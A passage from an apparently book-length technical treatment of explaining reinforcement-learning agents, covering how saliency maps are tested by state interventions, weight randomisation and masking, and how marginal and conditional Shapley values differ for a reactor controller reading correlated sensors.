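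Most of the correlations disappear when the researchers move the enemies themselves, which suggests that distance was not the cause. The test doesn't refute the hypothesis, though, partly because this part of it had less data. The correlation and p-value for enemy 2 under blurring imply about 115 observations, and with so few, a real correlation of 0.2 would often go undetected. A straight line also poorly describes an agent that reacts only when an enemy is a few steps away.

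### A wrong map or a wrong reading

Atrey and colleagues reasoned that a learned policy should respond the same way to situations with the same meaning, so saliency should follow the tunnel when it is moved. But training does not require this. An agent that always digs on the left may learn what to do about gaps in the left-hand columns and nothing about gaps elsewhere. A saliency map that highlights the left-hand gap would then be faithful, because the gap does affect the agent's output. A viewer would be wrong, though, to conclude from the gap's importance there that the agent aims at tunnels.

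These two errors need different tests. Moving the tunnel tests the reading of the map, but to test the map itself, a researcher would leave the tunnel where it is, fill it with bricks, and check whether the agent's output changes. If it didn't, the map would be wrong about that frame. The three case studies mostly test readings, so their failures are evidence more against how people use the maps than against the maps themselves.

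A later study of Pong gives a clear example of how saliency maps can be misread. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined an agent that scored well and whose saliency maps looked sensible. When they hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could no longer catch the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's position indicates the ball's height, and the agent had learned to rely on that. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. All three highlights may well have been correct, but a viewer would assume that the agent used the ball and the paddles as a person would.

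Hiding the opponent's paddle is not conclusive on its own, because the agent had never seen Pong without an opponent and might have failed because the situation was unfamiliar. In a second version, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, which breaks the link between its paddle and the ball. The agent's performance drops in this version too.

State interventions generally produce consistent situations, but the agent may never have met anything like them. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) started an Amidar agent on a board with one line segment already filled in. This board was slightly closer to a finished level than the normal start, yet the agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. To check whether such boards were harder, they trained new agents on boards with a few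 filled segments. These agents earned 77 per cent of the normal reward, so most of the original agent's loss came from what it had learned rather than from the difficulty of the board.

Blüml and colleagues dealt with the same problem by making games easier. In one altered version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. They tested people and agents on 15 games, each with one altered version. People did much better on the altered version in 11 games and somewhat better in two more. Even the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. So when a map suggests that an Atari agent has learned a general rule, it is safer to assume that the agent hasn't until somebody has tested it.

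Huber and colleagues raise a different objection to the case studies, which is that people both formed and checked the hypotheses by looking at saliency maps. This is fair for the tunnel, where the conclusion is that two bright patterns look different, but less fair for Amidar, where the results are regressions and averages over fixed boxes. A related problem is that Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses by watching episodes for "atypical, interesting or popular" behaviour, so three failures cannot show how often such readings fail in general.

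### Explanations that passed

Some explanations of agents have passed tests of this kind, usually when researchers intervened on the network itself. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent for CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. They used attribution, as saliency maps do, but applied it to a layer inside the network instead of to the pixels. They grouped that layer's activity into a few features and found that individual features responded to particular kinds of object, such as buzzsaws.

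They then edited the network's weights so that it no longer used the buzzsaw feature. If they had identified the feature correctly, the agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Over 10,000 levels, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, and its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. The edit therefore had only about two fifths of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

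The same analysis produced a claim much like the one about the diver, that the network at one moment mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. This time the claim had a definite meaning, because the researchers could show the coin feature responding where there was no coin, while the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent.

CoinRun generates its levels at random, which seems to have made its agents' features easier to interpret. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 fixed levels, two researchers judged about 20 per cent of the features interpretable on average, compared with about 84 per cent for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the proposed link between varied training and interpretable features highly unproven. If the link holds, it would help explain why maps of Atari agents have been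 so disappointing, since those agents see much the same screens every time they play.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the agent had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers looked at 128 channels, which are grids of activations inside the network, and picked out by eye 11 that seemed to activate wherever the cheese was. Huber and colleagues' objection would apply to this step too, but choosing by eye did no harm here because the check that followed relied on a count.

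For this check, the researchers replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. If the channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, the replacement should make little difference unless the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11 per cent when they matched. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. But moving the real cheese directed the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

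The most detailed explanation of this type concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a level with one wrong push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Sokoban agent plans ahead internally. They trained probes, which are small linear classifiers, on the network's activations at individual squares of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a route that the researchers could read before the agent carried it out.

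A probe can pick up information that the network contains but does not use, so the researchers also changed the agent's plan. They built levels with a short and a long solution, then added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and the start of the long route as the way to go. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

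| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random vectors alone sent the agent the long way round in about 30 per cent of cases, so the 56.2 per cent in the first row is much less impressive than it would look by itself. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, how a Sokoban network of this kind builds its plans. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and negative values at obstacles cancel the last few steps of a blocked route so that another can replace it.

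A heatmap of the same Sokoban board could show that a box matters. The probes give a testable prediction that the agent will push the box left, and a vector for changing "left" to "down" to see what happens. Bush and colleagues decided against saliency maps for this reason, citing Atrey and colleagues on how much the maps depend on subjective interpretation. In the maze and CoinRun work, researchers also measured how much their explanation missed by comparing the effect of their edit with that of actually moving the cheese or hiding the buzzsaws.

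Editing activations has a problem similar to that of blurred images. A large added vector may put the network into a condition that no real input produces, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Replacing activations with ones recorded in another maze reduces this risk, although the combination is still artificial. In the maze experiments, subtracting the activity associated with cheese made the agent much less likely to go for it, but adding more of that activity had no effect, which the simple account does not predict.

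### Running the test on a plant simulator

Researchers have seldom tried anything like this outside games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) states that counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning, which also depend on altered situations, have so far been applied only to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is an exception, because it evaluates its method on a simulator of diabetes patients approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. A simulated patient is fairly similar to a simulated plant, since both respond slowly and continuously to the controller's actions.

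Suppose a bar chart attributes the opening of a coolant valve to the reactor temperature. In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the claim might be: the reactor temperature is salient, so the controller has learned to detect that the reaction is speeding up, resulting in opening the valve before the temperature reaches its limit. An engineer could test it as follows:

1. Save the complete state of the simulator shortly before the valve opened, including anything the controller keeps in memory.
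2. Write down what the valve should do if the claim is true.
3. Start two runs from the saved state with the same random disturbances, and make the feed slightly more concentrated in one of them, so that the reaction speeds up. The simulator works out all the sensor readings that follow.
4. Start a third run with a change of similar size that the claim treats as irrelevant, such as a different level in a product tank.
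5. Repeat all this from a few hundred saved states and count how often the valve moves as predicted.

Simply overwriting the temperature reading would be quicker, but it would only simulate a broken sensor.

Controllers with a memory are harder to test. Atrey and colleagues used agents without memory and warn that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on agents with memory. If the reactor suddenly becomes hotter between two steps, the controller's memory still describes a cool reactor, so the controller faces a history that no plant could produce. Even the usual Atari agents without memory receive the last four frames together, so just after an intervention three of those frames still show the old situation. The engineer can avoid most of this problem by making the change earlier and more gradually, so that the controller observes it as it develops. The engineer can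 also edit the memory directly, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent.

The simulator may also be wrong. Tosch and colleagues had no source code or full specification for the Atari games, so they adjusted their versions until trained agents scored about as well on them as on the originals. A plant simulator is most reliable near normal operation, where engineers have data to compare it with, and an intervention deliberately moves the plant away from those conditions. If the controller also learned on that simulator, as Yokogawa's agents did, the test can't reveal errors that the controller and simulator share. Predictions of the controller's first response are more reliable than predictions about the next hour, because the policy in the simulator is the same network as in the plant and only the readings it receives can be wrong.

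The environment can undo some interventions. Amidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an enemy that a researcher moves jumps back to its scheduled place at the next step. Tosch and colleagues had to give the enemies new movement rules before such tests made sense. Plants have many simple automatic loops that would have a similar effect. If the engineer raises the level in a tank, a level controller may lower it again before the learned controller has time to respond.

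Most plant interventions are also fat-handed, meaning that they change several variables at once. A more concentrated feed raises the reactor temperature, but it also raises the jacket temperature and perhaps the pressure, so the test can confirm that the controller responds to a faster reaction without showing which sensor it uses. Witty and colleagues advise changing one component of the state at a time. This is easy with line segments in a maze but often impossible in a reactor, where the variables affect one another. The engineer can sometimes look for a disturbance that makes two readings diverge temporarily. For example, reactor controllers A and B act identically as long as the two temperatures agree. A sudden supply of colder coolant would cool the jacket outlet while the reactor was still too warm, and B would then open the valve further than A.

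## Testing a saliency map by randomising weights and masking inputs

Changing the state of a game or a plant requires a simulator, and it mostly tests what people conclude from a saliency map. Two tests of the map itself need only the network and some recorded inputs. In a randomisation test, the researcher replaces learned weights with random ones and checks that the map changes. In a masking test, the researcher hides or uncovers parts of the input in the order the map ranks them and measures the effect on the output.

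### Replacing the learned weights

A network's weights contain everything it has learned. If the saliency map stays the same after a researcher overwrites some of these weights, it can't have shown anything about what they contained. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based a test for image classifiers on this idea:

1. Compute the map of a picture with the trained network.
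2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They measured similarity in several ways, including rank correlation, which shows whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. Another measure compared the directions of the edges in the two maps.

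Plain gradient maps passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative ones to zero on the way back through the network, failed, since its maps looked the same however many layers were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network at all. (Part of this result came from a bug. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the guided maps do change once the randomisation reaches the early layers, but still not when only the last layer is random.)

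For methods that multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a person could still make out the bird in the map after several more rounds of randomisation. The bird stayed visible because multiplying by the pixel values preserves features of the picture in the map whatever the weights are. For instance, a pixel with value 0 scores 0 in any network.

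Failing the test is strong evidence against a map. An agent's output layer turns shared internal features into separate values for the actions, so a map that stays the same when this layer is random can't show why the agent preferred one action to another. But a failure applies only to the networks and pictures in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures containing two objects, with networks trained to identify one or the other, and found that both plain and guided backpropagation passed. With only one object in the picture, even a random network responds mainly to that object, so the maps before and after randomisation may legitimately be similar. Atari screens, with a few bright objects on a dark background, may have the same problem.

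Passing the weight-randomisation test is weak evidence that a saliency map is faithful to the policy. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and use the output to colour the pixels. Its map would explain nothing about the policy, but it would pass the test because changing any weight would change the map completely.

### Why many propagation methods fail

Guided backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that pass relevance back from the output to the input, using special rules for how each layer divides it. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of these methods on image classifiers. For seven of them, including the usual versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the maps hardly depended on the later layers. For one picture, the LRP map for "Persian cat" was practically identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel".

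For the rules that pass on only positive contributions, the reason is a fact about matrices. Each layer then corresponds to a matrix Z with no negative entries, and the map is

$$r = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v,$$

where v specifies which output to explain. As the number of layers grows, the product of such matrices usually approaches a matrix of the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this by v gives c(γᵀv), and γᵀv is a single number. The choice of output therefore changes only the overall strength of the map, which disappears when the researcher rescales the map for display.

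Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40 per cent to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first action, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. If it starts at the second action, the split after three layers is 0.496 to 0.504. The two maps are meant to explain opposite actions, but they would look the same to a viewer.

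DeepLIFT was the exception. It lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, it had the same problem as the other methods. They suggest that the problem had gone unnoticed because standard test images show only one kind of object, and because people who saw an odd map could blame the network.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these maps as showing the input information that a network uses, rather than a score for each input. That may make them useful for finding what information reaches the network, but an operator who wants to know why a valve opened instead of closing needs a map that depends on the action. Such methods are still used for agents, and Beylier and colleagues, for example, rely mainly on LRP. Whether an LRP map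 has this defect depends on its exact rule. The simplest version does not have it, and is equivalent to multiplying gradients by pixel values in common kinds of network.

### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues ran the first randomisation tests of methods that cover or blur parts of the input. They trained Deep Q-Networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and computed maps for 1,000 states of each game. They tested occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, and two methods from image classification, RISE and LIME. RISE covers the frame with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the agent's average output when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the frame into segments, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the segments present.

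Most of the maps depended clearly on the learned weights. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. To find out why, Huber and colleagues tried two modifications. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. The maps depended far more on the output layer when the method scored only the chosen action, as occlusion does, instead of adding up the squared changes for all actions.

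Huber and colleagues think that the original formula measures a general disturbance of the output layer. A little algebra supports this. If blurring a patch changes the activity of the last hidden layer by Δh, and W contains the output weights, the blur score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert W \Delta h \rVert^2.$$

With random weights, this quantity is on average proportional to the squared size of Δh, so the map shows roughly how much each patch disturbs the hidden layer, whatever the weights are. With a single action, the score also depends on the direction of Δh, so new weights change it. The earlier objection to this formula was that it mixes expected return with preference. These results show that it also contains little information about the layer where the preference arises.

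LIME passed on two measures of similarity but scored poorly on the third, which compares edges. The poor score is probably an artefact of how LIME divides a frame into segments. It uses the same segments for every version of the network and gives all the pixels in a segment the same score, so the borders between segments stay in place even when the scores change.

### The insertion test

To test whether the maps ranked the pixels correctly, Huber and colleagues started from a completely masked frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, beginning with those the map ranked highest. After each step they recorded the network's output for the action the agent had originally chosen. If the ranking is good, the output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. They did not use a deletion test, which starts from the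 full frame and masks the highest-ranked pixels first, because it too closely resembles how such maps are made.

The test had four variants. The mask was either black or random noise, and the output was either the action value, which mostly reflects how good the state is, or the advantage, which reflects the preference for the chosen action. The table lists the best method for each variant, with the score of randomly generated maps in brackets.

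| Game | Action value, black | Advantage, black | Action value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | blur 0.38 (0.40) |
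| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

No method did well on all four variants, even though Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen among them by their scores on this same test. SARFA generally did best for the advantage and occlusion did well for the action value, as their formulas would suggest, but only with black masking.

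In the last column, random maps beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Their lead is only 0.02 in each game, and their scores have standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2 across states, so they are probably not better than the methods. But a method that identifies what drives the agent's choice should have beaten them easily.

The colour of the mask explains much of this. Occlusion and SARFA had both made their maps with black patches. When Huber and colleagues made new occlusion maps of Ms. Pac-Man with grey patches, the action-value score rose from 0.54 to 2.98 with noise masking and fell from 3.08 to 0.32 with black masking. SARFA maps made by blurring showed a similar reversal. With these changes, both methods scored above the random maps in the two games where the random maps had scored higher.

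### Why the fill value matters so much

Reactor controller B, u = 5·x1 − 3·x2, shows how a different fill can reverse a ranking. Suppose both readings are 1, so the valve opens by 2. For any linear controller with weights wᵢ, uncovering reading i changes the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r),$$

where r is the fill value. If r = 0, uncovering the reactor temperature x1 adds 5 and uncovering the jacket temperature x2 subtracts 3, so a good map should put x1 first. If r = 2, uncovering x1 subtracts 5 and uncovering x2 adds 3, so x2 should come first. The controller and the situation are the same in both cases.

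An occlusion map with fill r scores reading i with the same expression. For a linear controller, such a map therefore achieves the largest possible area whenever the insertion test uses the same fill. Neural networks aren't linear, but the Atari results follow this pattern closely. A high insertion score may reflect little more than the test and the map hiding pixels in the same way.

The scores in the table can also reward overshooting the original output, although the test should reward a quick return to it. Huber and colleagues divided each action value by its value on the original frame, so every curve ends at 1. An area of 5.65 in Frostbite means that the agent valued partly blacked-out screens several times as highly as the real ones, though states with original values near zero may have inflated this average. Much of this score comes from overshooting on screens that the agent never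 saw in training.

Image classifiers give equally unstable results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on one network. When the most relevant pixels were masked first, the best-scoring method depended on the fill colour. When the least relevant pixels were masked first, the ranking of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and masking those areas removes little information.

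Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a masking score ranks the methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. So the method with the best average score may not give the most faithful map of the one picture an operator is looking at. The results come from a single network and dataset, so Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration of what can go wrong.

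Some scores use the sizes of the attributions instead of only their order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula for one of these, called infidelity:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\!\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\right)^2\right].$$

Here φ contains the attributions, s is the model's output and I is a random change to the input x. The score is 0 if the attributions always predict the effect of the change correctly. For controller B, the attributions 5 and −3 give a score of 0 for any change. For a neural network, the evaluator still has to choose the changes, and very small ones favour gradient maps by construction.

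No fill value for masked inputs is neutral, but researchers can at least report which one they used and why. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* uses a different fill value for each game in its insertion and deletion tests, which is sensible but makes scores hard to compare across games.

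### Sensor readings and lost reward

Most plant controllers read lists of numbers rather than images. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that covers agents with either kind of input. Its six environments include Cart Pole, where the agent uses four readings to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs. Two of its scores measure how often the agent's action stays the same when the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked readings are set to zero. Two others measure how much the output for the chosen action changes when a little random noise is added to these readings. The table shows results for three of the seven methods on Cart Pole.

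| Method | Same action, top readings zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, bottom readings zeroed (higher is better) | Output change, noise on top readings (higher is better) | Output change, noise on bottom readings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

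TabularSHAP is the best of the seven methods on the two zeroing scores. On the two noise scores it ranks the readings backwards, since noise on those it ranked lowest changed the output more than noise on those it ranked highest. TabularLIME shows the opposite pattern. This may be partly because the zeroing scores measure changes of action, while the noise scores measure changes in the output for one action. For an agent that estimates action values, that output also changes when all the values rise or fall together.

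TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees, so Rudin's objection to surrogates applies. It had the best result in seven of the eight zeroing comparisons across the four environments with numerical inputs. Xiong and colleagues attribute its middling results with noise to the weak theoretical basis of perturbation, but setting a reading to zero is also a perturbation, and usually a bigger one. In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright. In a plant whose readings are deviations from normal, zeroing a sensor likewise gives the controller a normal reading.

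The benchmark has two further weaknesses. Xiong and colleagues ranked the readings once by the size of their attributions and once with the signs included, then reported the better result. This gives methods with negative attributions two attempts, while SARFA and the blur method, whose scores are never negative, get only one. They also report no scores for random rankings, the comparison that exposed the problem in the Atari benchmark.

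The best evidence offered for TabularSHAP comes from outside the benchmark. In the combat game Naraka: Bladepoint, trained bots kept repeating an attack before using a skill that should have followed at once. The explanation pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers then found a bug that stopped the game from registering that the bot was still on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the bots learned the correct sequence, which confirmed the explanation in a way that none of the scores could.

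Another way to score an explanation is to disturb whatever it marked as critical and measure how much reward the agent loses over whole runs. Cheng and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which disturbing the non-critical parts should make little difference to the reward.

Measuring lost reward can reveal consequences of hiding an input that a single frame cannot, but the loss also depends on what happens afterwards. If a researcher hides the temperature from a reactor controller for a few minutes, the reactor may drift into a state that the controller never met in training, and much of the loss may come from its poor decisions there. In another plant, a simple safety loop might correct the error at once, and the reward would barely fall even though the saliency map had correctly marked temperature as important. A fair test would at least compare the loss with the loss from hiding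 the same number of randomly chosen inputs for the same length of time.

### Agents that train with hidden information

All these masking tests use inputs that the network never saw in training, and some methods can exploit this. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) gives an example from image classification. Some methods search for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the network's answer at "bird" when the rest of the picture is random noise. They score extremely well on masking tests. But in one photograph the chosen pixels formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the original, and the network recognised the shape of the mask.

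One remedy is to retrain a network on masked pictures, but the result then concerns the new network. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that masking changes the inputs while retraining changes the model. They also criticise randomisation tests for changing the model. This criticism is less convincing, since a randomisation test deliberately compares the maps of two different models.

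Wäldchen and colleagues avoided the dilemma by hiding information during training. They trained agents to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to get four in a row. They hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces but still showed which spaces were occupied, so the agent could always find a legal move. The agent for the main experiment had trained with up to half of the colours hidden, so a board with half its colours missing was not an unusual input.

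They then held a tournament between saliency methods. On each turn, a method explained the move that the agent would have made on the full board. The agent then chose its actual move after seeing the colours of only the half of the pieces that the method ranked highest. Its opponent was the same agent with a different method choosing the pieces. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, and a method won by selecting the information that the agent needed.

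DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and a method that directly searches for a sufficient set of pieces did best. Plain gradients and LRP were weaker, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last. Wäldchen and colleagues also collected 500 boards where the agent was about to win and checked whether each method found the three pieces that the winning move would complete. DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation did well on this test too.

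Guided backpropagation could succeed in the tournament despite failing the randomisation test because the tournament measures whether the selected pieces are enough to play well, not whether they are the reason for the original move. A map that highlights the pieces in promising lines of play can help the agent even if it would highlight much the same pieces for a different move. The searching method, for example, often chose pieces that led to the right move for a different reason.

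Training with hidden colours also weakened the agent, which won 66 per cent of its games against a standard search program, compared with 94 per cent for an agent trained on full boards. A third agent, trained with up to all of the colours hidden, often moved almost at random when it saw fewer than half of them. Wäldchen and colleagues think its training gave it too little incentive to hedge between moves when it had almost no information. So training a network on masked inputs is not enough to make its output on them meaningful.

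Plant engineers could use the same approach by hiding random sensors while a controller trains in simulation. This might be worthwhile anyway, because real sensors fail. The engineers would have to measure how much it reduced performance, and the test would apply only to the controller trained this way.

### Predicting new decisions instead of masking

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) presents CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark that tests explanations without masking. It uses policies with different habits in the open-world game Crafter. A language model reads a written explanation of a policy and predicts the policy's decision in an unseen state. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions. This is a stronger test than uncovering pixels in a single frame, because the explanation has to apply to new situations and there is no fill value to choose.

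However, the evaluator may start with a lot of knowledge about the game. If most policies drink when thirsty, it can predict this without any explanation, so the score should be compared with that of the evaluator's unaided guesses. The benchmark is meant to favour explanations that describe the particular policy's preferences rather than general facts about Crafter.

Whether the predictions are correct also depends on which states the test includes. A description of reactor controller A would predict every move of controller B in normal operation, so the test would need some states where the two temperatures differ.

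## Shapley values for controllers that read correlated sensors

Attributing a plant controller's actions to its sensors is a convenient way to explain them, because the readings come from named instruments that an engineer can check separately. The Shapley value is a popular kind of attribution, which people usually compute with SHAP, a software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) lists earlier applications to controllers for traffic signals, drones and automatic docking.

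Sensor readings in a plant tend to rise and fall together because the same heat and fluids reach many of the sensors. The two main versions of the Shapley value treat this correlation differently, and they give different results for reactor controllers A and B.

### Dividing an output among sensors

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the result of a joint effort fairly among the participants. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A bill needs a majority of the 100 seats, so any two parties can pass it but no party can pass it alone. Suppose the parties back the bill one at a time in random order. The second party to do so gives the bill its majority, and each party is second in a third of the orders.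 All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, despite their different sizes.

In general, let v(C) be the result that a group C achieves, and let n be the number of participants. The Shapley value of participant i is the average difference that i makes on joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

Here F is the set of all participants, and |C| is the number of participants in C. The sum covers every group C that excludes i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of C join before i.

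Shapley proved that no other division meets all four of these conditions. The shares add up to the whole result. Two participants who always make the same difference get equal shares, and one who never makes a difference gets nothing. If a game is a weighted sum of two others, each participant's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in those two games.

For a controller, the participants are the sensor readings, and v(C) is the action it would take given only the readings in C. The bars in a Shapley chart therefore add up exactly to the action minus the controller's average action. Both versions of the Shapley value have this property even when they contradict each other, so it makes a chart look complete but is not evidence that the chart is faithful.

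### Filling in the missing readings

A network needs a number for every input, so somebody has to decide what v(C) means when some readings are missing. Both versions replace the missing readings with recorded values and average the controller's output f over them. The marginal version draws these values from all the plant's records, whatever the known sensors show. The conditional version uses only records in which the known sensors had their present values:

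$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C\bigr].$$

Here x_C stands for the known readings and X with the subscript C̄ for the missing ones. (Other papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".)

The conditional and marginal formulas are easy to confuse. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula but approximated it with the marginal one. A paper may therefore print one formula and show a chart computed with the other.

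### The calculation for controllers A and B

Controller A follows the rule u = 2·x1 and controller B follows u = 5·x1 − 3·x2, where x1 is the reactor temperature and x2 is the jacket temperature. In normal operation the two temperatures are equal and average 0. Suppose both are now 1.

In the marginal version, a missing reading contributes its average, 0. If only x1 is known, A's output is 2·1 = 2 and B's is 5·1 − 3·0 = 5. If only x2 is known, A's output is 2·0 = 0 and B's is 5·0 − 3·1 = −3.

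In the conditional version, knowing one reading is enough to know the other, because they are always equal. If one is 1, so is the other, and both controllers open the valve by 2.

| Known readings | A, marginal | B, marginal | A, conditional | B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With two sensors there are only two joining orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences. The marginal values are:

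$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad \phi_1 &= \tfrac12[(2-0)+(2-0)] = 2, & \phi_2 &= \tfrac12[(0-0)+(2-2)] = 0,\\
\text{B:}\quad \phi_1 &= \tfrac12[(5-0)+(2-(-3))] = 5, & \phi_2 &= \tfrac12[(-3-0)+(2-5)] = -3.
\end{aligned}
$$

The conditional values are the same for both controllers:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(2-0)+(2-2)] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(2-0)+(2-2)] = 1.$$

The marginal values, (2, 0) and (5, −3), correctly show that A ignores the jacket sensor and that B uses it to close the valve. The conditional values credit A's unused sensor with half of the action. They are also the same for both controllers, although the controllers would act very differently if the temperatures diverged.

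Real sensors are never perfectly correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The best estimate of one reading is then ρ times the other, and the same steps give conditional values of (2 − ρ, ρ) for A and (5 − 4ρ, 4ρ − 3) for B. At a correlation of 0.9, these are (1.1, 0.9) and (1.4, 0.6), which would be hard to tell apart on a screen. At 0.75, B's values are (2, 0), so the jacket sensor gets no credit even though B depends on it heavily.

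### What each version is true to

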